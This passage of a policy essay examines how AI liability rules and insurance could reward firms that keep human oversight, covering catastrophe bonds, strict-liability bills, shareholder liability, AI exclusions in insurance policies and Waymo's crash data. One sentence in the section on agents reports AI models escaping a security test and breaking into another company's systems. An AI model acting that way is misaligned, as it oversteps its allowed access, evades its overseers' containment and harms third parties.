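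They estimate that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum covered each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers describes this as a starting point that could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulators who might require it. Friedman's estimate for Hurricane Katrina was $125 billion, so even the larger figure would cover only 4% of a disaster on that scale.

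Developers would now pay less for disasters they could have covered themselves, which creates the usual moral hazard. Reti and Weil would counter this by adjusting each developer's payments according to an independent index of its safety practices. The effect would be modest at the starting size. If a good score cut the rate from 14% to 10%, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year, whereas Reti and Weil estimate that the leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

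The contract must also define the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but the event might not match the harm. One proposal is to freeze the money when the event happens and release it after a court confirms who was liable. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid arguments about blame, but it would let a careless developer share the cost with careful ones.

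Another reason for investors to hesitate is that a serious AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also refuse because the contract was unclear or they did not know how to estimate the risk.

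### Strict liability without insurance

The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power (provisionally 10²⁶ operations) would owe damages even if they had been careful. If one developer built on another's model, victims could recover full damages from either of them. A developer that let the public download its model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving versions other people made from it.

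Suppose the electricity company ran its network with one of these general-purpose models and dismissed its engineers. After a blackout, the developer could owe the victims $2 billion. The electricity company would owe nothing under the bill, which exempts deployers independent of the developer, though victims could still sue the company for negligence under existing law. If the company used software built only for switching power lines, the bill would probably not apply, because it excludes models made for one well-defined task.

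The developer could not require the electricity company to reimburse it, because the bill cancels such clauses. But it could refuse to supply network operators that had no staffed control room, or charge them more. This is the main way the bill might encourage oversight by deployers, and it depends on the developer being able to check the staffing. A developer that could not check might run the service itself. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists developers moving into their customers' businesses as a drawback of strict liability, along with less open-source development. But a developer that ran the service could have better incentives, because it would both choose the staff and pay for the blackout.

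The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. If a developer worth $500 million were held liable for a $2 billion blackout, its owners would lose $500 million whether or not liability was strict. Strict liability makes them more likely to lose that sum because it makes it easier for victims to win.

Passive investors and lenders are exempt too. But the bill treats any person who controls a developer "through day-to-day managerial authority" over its models as a developer. This could include a parent company, and arguably a founder who both owns and runs the business. Such a founder might face unlimited personal liability, like the presidents of California's state banks in the 1890s. A court would have to decide whether the wording covers such a founder.

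The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), divides responsibility differently. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective model, with each one's final share depending on how much it contributed to the harm. The factors that determine whether a model is defective include its mechanisms for human control, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A developer whose software could not be stopped partway through an operation would be easier to sue, and an electricity company that used the software without assigning anyone to stop it might have to pay a share.

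### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal bill on advanced AI, and it relies on audits. Representatives from both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with a developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill does not require insurance, but Weil thinks a simple amendment could add it, since it already provides for licensed auditors and federal oversight.

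Progress has been slow. In late August, one Democratic supporter was pressing for a committee to consider the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

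Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October but has not yet introduced it as a bill. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, including people who had never dealt with the developer.

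A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose both developers and operators of AI agents to criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc says developers would be judged on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A developer that set such limits would escape liability, so this bill works more like a negligence rule than the CLAIM Act does.

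The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, deals more directly with judgment-proof developers and has separate rules for developers and deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable if it misused a system or modified it without permission, but it could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent. A deployer would therefore have some reason to avoid buying from a developer that might go bankrupt. But it might have little reason to keep its own engineers for ordinary software failures, because a solvent developer would take its place in court.

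California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law's supporters wanted to stop companies from blaming the AI itself. Victims must still establish that the defendant was liable, and the law doesn't ensure that the defendant can pay damages.

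### The White House and liability

The Trump administration has preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, with nobody legally responsible.

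It is also unclear how courts would divide the blame, and liability deters less if each party expects another to pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on whether the developer or the business using a model should pay, or on how careful a developer must be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds cloud providers and companies that customise a model to the list of possible defendants.

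In late September President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed a non-binding accord with leading AI companies that endorsed outside auditors. On 9 October the task force warned developers to disclose incidents and repair any harm. It then changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that at a private meeting on 12 November, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, because fear of enforcement might stop companies from reporting them.

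That recommendation concerns action by regulators, so it would not in itself prevent victims from suing. But the worry behind it also applies to damages, because insurers and courts need to know about near misses, and companies are more likely to report them if reporting does them little harm. A legislature could try protecting companies that report promptly and penalising those that conceal an incident, while leaving victims' claims alone. Michigan's fuel tank owners faced similar incentives, with higher premiums if they reported a leak and fines if they hid one.

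### Double liability for a technology company

None of these proposals would charge ordinary shareholders. Copying the old banking rule would charge them little, because companies can now set par value at almost nothing. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets them issue shares with no par value.

| Company | Par value per share | Approximate shares in 2025 | Most that double liability could raise |
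|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $0.001 | 12 billion | $12 million |
| Microsoft | $0.00000625 | 7.4 billion | $46,000 |
| Meta | $0.000006 | 2.5 billion | $15,000 |

A modern law would need to use the market value of the shares and choose a date for measuring it. The shares might be worth nothing the day after a disaster. The price each shareholder originally paid would be a worse measure, because founders usually paid almost nothing for their shares and are best placed to prevent the disaster. An average price over the previous year would avoid both problems, although shareholders could then owe far more than their shares were worth just before the failure.

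This would double the exposure of the electricity company's owners, from the $200 million the company is worth to $400 million. The added 1% yearly risk of a blackout would then cost them $4 million a year, still less than the $5 million they save by dismissing the engineers. They would need more than $500 million at stake for the risk to outweigh the savings. In general, a charge based on market value adds least at small companies, which may be the least able to pay for the harm they do.

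Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a stronger rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their shares, with no upper limit. The rule would not help banks, suppliers or other creditors that had chosen to deal with the company, because they, unlike accident victims, can negotiate better terms or refuse to lend.

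After the $2 billion blackout, the company's $200 million would fall $1.8 billion short. Someone with $2,000 of shares owns 1/100,000 of the company and would owe $18,000. He would not owe more if other shareholders failed to pay, so he need not investigate their finances before buying. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shares could therefore still trade easily, whereas a rule that let victims collect everything from the richest shareholder would make shares riskier for the rich to own.

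The rule could change the electricity company's decision even if it were badly enforced. The company's owners would only need to expect to lose $300 million beyond their investment, a sixth of the shortfall. Receivers of national banks collected about half of what they levied on shareholders, though those levies were much smaller relative to each shareholder's investment.

Shareholders could try to escape liability by selling their shares before the claims arrive. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when claims first arrived or when managers first learned that large claims were likely, whichever came earlier. This rule works reasonably well for a blackout, which happens at a known time, but it would be harder to apply to an AI system that had given bad medical advice for years before anyone noticed.

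Janet Cooper Alexander objected in 1992 that a state court often has no authority over shareholders who live elsewhere and have no other connection with the state. Victims might have to pursue thousands of people in dozens of courts. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that legislation could overcome such obstacles. Congress had given receivers a national claim against bank shareholders, but the BancoKentucky receiver still spent years suing in several states.

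Joseph Grundfest raised a more serious objection the same year. He argued that investors beyond the reach of American courts would buy up risky shares, because they would pay more for them than investors who might owe damages. Others could use financial contracts to profit from a company's success without owning its shares. The law would therefore change who owned dangerous companies but collect very little in damages. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that evasion on this scale would be expensive and that lawmakers could make it harder.

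The little historical evidence is more favourable to proposals for unlimited shareholder liability. Until 1931 California imposed proportional unlimited liability on companies in general, not just on banks. Mark Weinstein studied share prices around the change and found little sign that investors valued the move to limited liability. American Express shares also traded under unlimited liability until 1965. But investors may have thought that these companies were unlikely to owe more than they had. They might also worry more about a company whose product could cause a trillion dollars of harm, and international trading is far easier now.

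Collecting from shareholders would be harder today in some ways, because most American shares are registered in the name of a central nominee and a receiver would have to trace the real owners through brokers. Foreign owners might pay only if a court in their own country enforced the debt. A hedge fund could hold dangerous shares through a company with no other assets, as BancoKentucky's shareholders held theirs. But a large index fund is easy to find and could usually pay. If it owned 5% of the electricity company, it would owe $90 million after the blackout, which would cost each of its savers very little. It would also have enough votes to ask the managers about the engineers, but it might not bother over one small company among thousands.

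Hansmann and Kraakman's rule might fit privately held AI developers better, because they often have a few rich owners who follow the business closely. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Under the rule, that stake would have made Microsoft liable for about 27% of any damages that OpenAI could not pay. Employees with shares would also be liable, and some might lose their homes over a decision they had opposed. The large owners would also have a reason to sell to the public before anything went wrong, as insiders at New York's banks did in 1929.

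## How insurers treat AI risk and human review

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. During 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sold AI policies with fairly low limits. Some insurers have started asking how companies supervise their AI systems, but none appears to have published a discount for human oversight.

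Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If a company's software injured somebody, its general liability policy would usually pay, as it would for any other accident. Insurers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*) and never set a price for it. A July 2026 industry report cited by Allen estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. Staff of Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), helped write the report. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if businesses worry about silent cover.

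### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes the three versions.

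| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". CG 35 08 uses the same definition. Neither form makes an exception for work that a person has checked.

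Suppose the electricity company uses a language model to propose switching operations, and an engineer approves a bad one that starts a fire. Under CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for the damage, just as it could if nobody had reviewed the proposal. American courts usually resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour, but many also read "arising out of" broadly, so the two sides would probably end up in court.

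The exclusion therefore makes AI more expensive to use without making unsupervised AI more expensive than supervised AI. It can still encourage oversight indirectly by putting losses back on the owners. The $250 million company in the earlier example, which dropped oversight once its blind cover passed $800 million, would find oversight worthwhile again if an exclusion removed that cover. But a poorer company would stay careless, and its victims would have less money to claim.

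Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used may be enough to remove cover. Policyholder Pulse reports that Berkley offers this wording for policies that protect directors, professionals and the trustees of benefit plans. The exclusion's definition of AI is so broad that it might include an ordinary statistical model, according to Reuters' *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025).

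### How many insurers use them

According to Allen, more than 60 American insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have filed AI exclusions with state regulators. He cites a report in The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Minnesota was the only state without one.

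Each record is a permission to use a form, so one insurer operating in 40 states could presumably account for 40 of them. The records do not show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the form it filed. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes an executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the forms and did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of the start-up Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover.

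Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects some insurers to hold back from broad exclusions because they make a policy less attractive, and others to charge extra for AI coverage instead. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

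Allen argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited, and that insurers are therefore regulating AI by withdrawing cover for it. This is still a forecast, because most companies adopted AI while silent cover lasted, so few have yet had to choose between AI and insurance.

### What other policies still cover

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business policy. Allen counts 13 of the 112 combinations as covered, 9 as partly covered and 90 as excluded. This count makes the gaps look larger than they are, because a company needs only one of its policies to pay. For example, an employment policy can cover a discrimination claim over a hiring tool even if the company's cyber policy doesn't. However, CG 40 47 removes the cover for physical damage that was then available under general liability.

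Agents create a different gap in coverage, because some cyber policies depend on what a "user" did. If that word means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover what a company's own agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that agents are raising new questions for insurers that have spent years defining a hack. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for agents as well.

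A company without cover can recover little from its AI supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI does protect customers against intellectual property claims. If the electricity company paid $1 million a year for its model, it could recover at most $1 million after the $2 billion blackout. Allen sees this as unfair to smaller businesses, and it often will be. The limit has one advantage for oversight, because it leaves the loss with the company that decides whether to keep the engineers, up to the amount that company can pay.

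### Specialist AI policies

Several insurers and start-ups now sell policies that name AI explicitly. The table draws on Allen's account and, for Testudo, on Big "I"'s.

| Seller | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed standard | Pays when measured accuracy or error rates miss the target |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
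| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, with certification and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Claims by others over AI errors, injuries, damage, infringement and leaked data | For companies that use suppliers' AI, not those that sell or customise it; no "invasive" audits |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

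Insurers are adding more AI cover through ordinary policies. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote AI explicitly into seven of its products in June 2026. In December the cyber insurer Coalition announced additions meant to "expand and affirm" its cover for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

Most public information about how well these products work comes from their sellers. GARP (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Armilla's chief executive said its cover could encourage companies worried about faulty chatbots to adopt AI. That may be right, but it is a claim about sales, and there seems to be no independent study of whether companies with these policies have fewer accidents than similar companies without them.

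Coverage limits are better documented, and they are small. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly explored setting up captives, which are insurers owned by a single customer. Trout would bar captives from his mandate.

Low policy limits also keep discounts for human oversight small. On a $50 million policy, dismissing the electricity company's engineers would add only $500,000 a year to expected claims, so even a fully informed insurer would have little reason to offer a bigger discount than that for keeping them. That discount and the owners' own expected loss of $2 million add up to $2.5 million, half of what the owners save by dismissing the engineers. The policy would need to cover more than $300 million to change their decision, and $300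 million is reportedly the most that OpenAI could get.

### What insurers ask about human review

AIUC's certification standard, AIUC-1, contains the most specific terms. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control requiring "an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review". Another requires a way for users to give feedback and intervene in real time, and is the listed control closest to a power to stop the system.

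A company could meet the wording of the first control by sending alerts to someone who has six seconds to deal with each one. The standard also calls for "formal approval processes", according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But the controls listed by LatticeFlow AI mention approval only for changes to the AI system, such as a new version, and not for individual high-stakes actions. They do not clearly require an engineer to sign off every switching operation.

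Outside testing gives the standard more force than a questionnaire would. A reviewer at Resilient Cyber praises it for requiring three kinds of third-party test instead of trusting companies' own assessments, but finds the safety controls, which include human review, "incredibly opaque and subjective".

Professional liability insurers ask less precise questions. AmTrust's *Lawyers Professional Liability Application* has a box to tick if a law firm allows "Artificial Intelligence software to draft documents". Firms that tick it are asked for a description, but the item includes no question about whether a lawyer checks the drafts. In Britain, one law firm's owner told the Law Gazette that the renewal form had questions about AI policies, risk plans and "what staff were doing with it". The broker Gallagher advises American law firms, in *AI in the Practice*, that insurers increasingly treat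 the lack of a written AI policy as a risk factor. But a firm can easily write a policy without changing how its staff work.

Human review can also affect whether a claim succeeds. Most lawyers' policies have no explicit AI exclusion, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. But if a firm files a brief citing six invented cases and a court finds that nobody verified them properly, the insurer might argue that filing the brief was not a legal service. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, discuss a report suggesting that underwriters may be prepared to cover a person's failure to notice a language model's mistake. Insurers know this risk well because professionals have always overlooked errors, usually in one client's work at a time.

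WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release about insurance for architects and engineers, links cover to oversight most directly, but it is a weaker source that quotes no policy and gives no figures. It describes a "carve-back" as the most common result when a firm negotiates over an AI exclusion. The insurer restores cover for AI tools "used under human oversight" but still excludes autonomous use. If insurers often agree to this, it matters more than any discount, because a firm that removed its reviewers would lose all its cover for AI.

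An insurer can generally enforce such terms by refusing a claim if the company broke a condition or gave false answers on its application. That would deter a company that expected the policy to save it, but the electricity company would go bankrupt after a $2 billion blackout with or without a $50 million policy. If the insurer refused to pay because the company had dismissed its engineers, the owners would lose nothing more and the victims would lose $50 million. Inspections during the year, with the threat of cancelling the policy, would affect the owners sooner.

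There is no known published premium discount for human oversight. Insurers may offer one privately or include one in rate filings that have gone unnoticed. But a company thinking of dismissing its reviewers cannot look up how much its premium would rise, so any discount probably has little influence on the decision.

### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and found that they mostly based their answers on opinion, not data. Many could not tell whether a customer was using AI. Allen's examples of losses range from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million for a fraud using faked video of executives, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. He attributes all three to systems that confidently produce false content, but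 the fraudsters faked the video on purpose and Anthropic's case was about copying books. Insurers would need to price these as separate risks, which leaves even less data on each.

Models also change faster than policies, which usually last a year. A company can replace its model halfway through, so insurers may learn little about next year's claims from last year's. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restricted access to them. It said insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

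The hardest problem, as in cyber insurance, is that one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and the total will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. Roughly $20 million is therefore enough to cover claims in almost any year. If all the companies run the same model and a fault affects every one of them, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once in a century it will owe $1 billion. Expected claims are $10 million a year in both cases. But if investors want 5% a year for putting $1 billion at risk, the insurer must also pay them $50 million a year.

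This could make human oversight worth more to an insurer than the reduction in average claims. If each company's engineers caught the shared fault 80% of the time, independently of engineers elsewhere, the bad year would bring about 200 claims instead of 1,000. Expected claims would fall by $8 million a year, and the cost of capital by another $40 million. The insurer could then cut each company's premium by about $48,000, of which only $8,000 would come from lower claims. The saving on capital would shrink if engineers at different companies relied on similar AI tools to check the work and so missed the same errors.

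Insurers do not seem to price oversight this way. They have mostly responded to shared faults by keeping coverage limits low or excluding AI from policies. Allen thinks shared faults are a worse problem for AI than for cyber risk, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others running the same software. The difference may be smaller than he suggests. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which he also cites, one faulty update disabled computers at companies around the world.

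### Insurers have covered new risks before

Insurers have no record of claims when a technology is new. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation, which he judges roughly right, while a government report of the period estimated one in 20,000 years. He thinks the risk from AI should be easier to estimate, because insurers can test a live AI system cheaply and nobody could do that with a reactor.

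The nuclear case shows that insurers can make sensible estimates from very little data. But serious accidents were so rare that insurers could check those estimates only loosely, and they took on the risk under a law that capped what they and the operators might owe. With AI, insurers are also limiting what they might owe, but through their own policy terms.

Testing helps most with fairly common faults. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, an insurer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. That is practical for a customer service chatbot but much harder for software whose worst failures depend on the state of an entire electricity network. Testing the model also doesn't show how well people supervise it. An insurer could test the supervisors separately by including a dangerous switching operation in a simulated shift and checking whether anyone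 stops it.

Cyber insurance is a more recent precedent. Trout notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and that the business is profitable even though insurers price much of it by the customer's size and sector. Insurers can make a profit by charging enough on average, even if they don't charge careless customers more than careful ones.

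The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risk. The new products of 2026 support their view that cover will be available. It is much less certain whether cover will be large enough for the largest possible harms, or whether insurers will distinguish between well-supervised and unsupervised systems.

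### Allen's proposals

Allen accepts that the market may develop without help but thinks this would take too long, since cyber insurance took about 20 years. He makes four proposals. State regulators would work with federal agencies to limit overbroad exclusions and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's began requiring for cyber risk in 2019. Congress would prepare a backstop for catastrophes, modelled on nuclear insurance, in which the government would pay only after private insurers and the AI industry had paid. Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems. A federal agency would run a database of AI incidents.

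With a duty to declare, companies would at least know which losses they bear themselves. The backstop could lead insurers to offer higher limits, but it would increase moral hazard over the largest losses.

Verification is the proposal most relevant to oversight, because a verifier could visit a control room and watch people work. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the proposal, also paid for Allen's research. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on a verifier would still risk its own money. These are real safeguards, but the company would still choose and pay its verifier.

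The database would be the cheapest of the four, and Allen wants it first because the others depend on its data. He would model the voluntary part on the American system that lets pilots report near misses confidentially, and make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. To help insurers price human oversight, each report would need to record who was supervising the system and whether they could have stopped it. Insurers would also need to know how many similar systems ran without an incident, with and without supervision. Without those counts, a finding that 60 of 100 reported failures happened under human review could mean that review is useless or just that most companies still use it.

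## Whether the measures would favour firms that keep human oversight

Insurers publish no discount for human oversight at present, but they could start offering one, and legislatures could make cover compulsory. For that to help the companies that keep people in control, six things have to be true:

1. When an automated system fails, the people it harms can trace the harm to a company and claim for it.
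2. The measure puts the cost on whoever decided to automate.
3. Human oversight lowers that cost.
4. Insurers can tell effective oversight from the nominal kind.
5. The difference in price exceeds the savings from removing people.
6. Competitors face the same rule.

Under double liability, no one has to inspect a firm's human oversight, because a receiver charges the owners if the firm fails. But the owners have to judge for themselves whether that oversight works.

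### Harm that somebody can claim for

A collision with a driverless car is among the easiest automation failures to claim for, because there is an injured person, a damaged vehicle and a recording from the car's sensors.

The measures would do less to favour human oversight in a blackout if courts limited who could sue. New York courts accepted that Consolidated Edison, the city's electricity supplier, had been grossly negligent in the blackout of 1977. Yet in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) the state's highest court refused to let a tenant sue the company after he fell on a dark staircase in a common area of his building. The landlord held the electricity contract for that area, and the judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. If a court followed that reasoning after the hypothetical $2 billion blackout, much of the harm would never lead to a claim. Insurers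 would then charge less, and the owners would have less financial reason to keep the engineers.

Other failures leave even less to claim for. Someone whose job application a program wrongly rejects will rarely find out why.

### The company that decides

Waymo designs its cars' software, runs the fleet and decides how many people watch it, so a charge on Waymo falls on the company that controls human oversight. More commonly, a company such as an electricity company buys software from a developer and decides for itself how many people oversee it. Most American proposals would charge the developer rather than the buyer.

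### What supervision adds to a driverless car

Whether human oversight reduces an automated system's losses depends heavily on how good the system is. Waymo's early tests around Phoenix covered 6.1 million miles, almost all with a trained operator behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's own analysis, reports 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if operators had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts. On those figures, the operators prevented about three in five of the total contacts. The simulations rest on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and the mileage was too small to support conclusions about severe crashes.

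Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco with and without a safety driver, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

| Who was driving | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, no driver | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, no driver (pilot) | 0.46 million | 58.6 |
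| Cruise, no driver (full service) | 0.27 million | 63.9 |

Waymo's driverless cars crashed about as often as supervised ones, while Cruise's crashed roughly four times as often. The samples are tiny, with 14 crashes at Waymo and 44 at Cruise. In data that Cruise published, human ride-hail drivers had crash rates of 36 and 51, so part of Cruise's excess may reflect where it drove and what it counted as a crash. Still, both companies removed the human supervisor in the same city and seem to have got very different results. An insurer that charged them the same premium per mile would have subsidised Cruise.

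### Waymo's record

Since then, Waymo has built the best safety record of any system that works without a person at the controls. Three analyses compare its record with that of human drivers.

The largest comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers is Waymo's own. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require and compares them with police records for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that never reach the police. By this method, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 180. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

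Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 in a separate paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). According to the institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), they discarded duplicates and then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police.

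The third analysis, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, uses insurance claims. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that it found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries in 25.3 million miles.

| Analysis | Waymo's role | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
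| Waymo | Did the analysis | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | Supplied mileage and crash reports | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Swiss Re | Collaborated | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |

Waymo's involvement in this research is less of a concern because outsiders can check the crash reports and mileage, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found almost the same reduction in injuries. The advantage varies by city. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Newer human-driven cars are a tougher comparison, but the reduction in injury claims against them was still 90%.

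None of these studies compares a driverless car with the same car under human supervision, so they don't show whether oversight makes the car safer. The average human driver is a poor proxy for a supervisor because that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the institute's data, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. But companies don't have to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate for supervised cars.

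Waymo also still uses remote staff, whom its cars can contact for help in confusing situations, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. A premium discount for having someone in the driver's seat would not have covered this arrangement.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it had its worst trouble of 2026. After incidents in May, California restricted Waymo's freeway driving and the company made corrections. In June, it recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

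According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. On 11 November the state barred Waymo from its freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then voluntarily stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt in the state that year.

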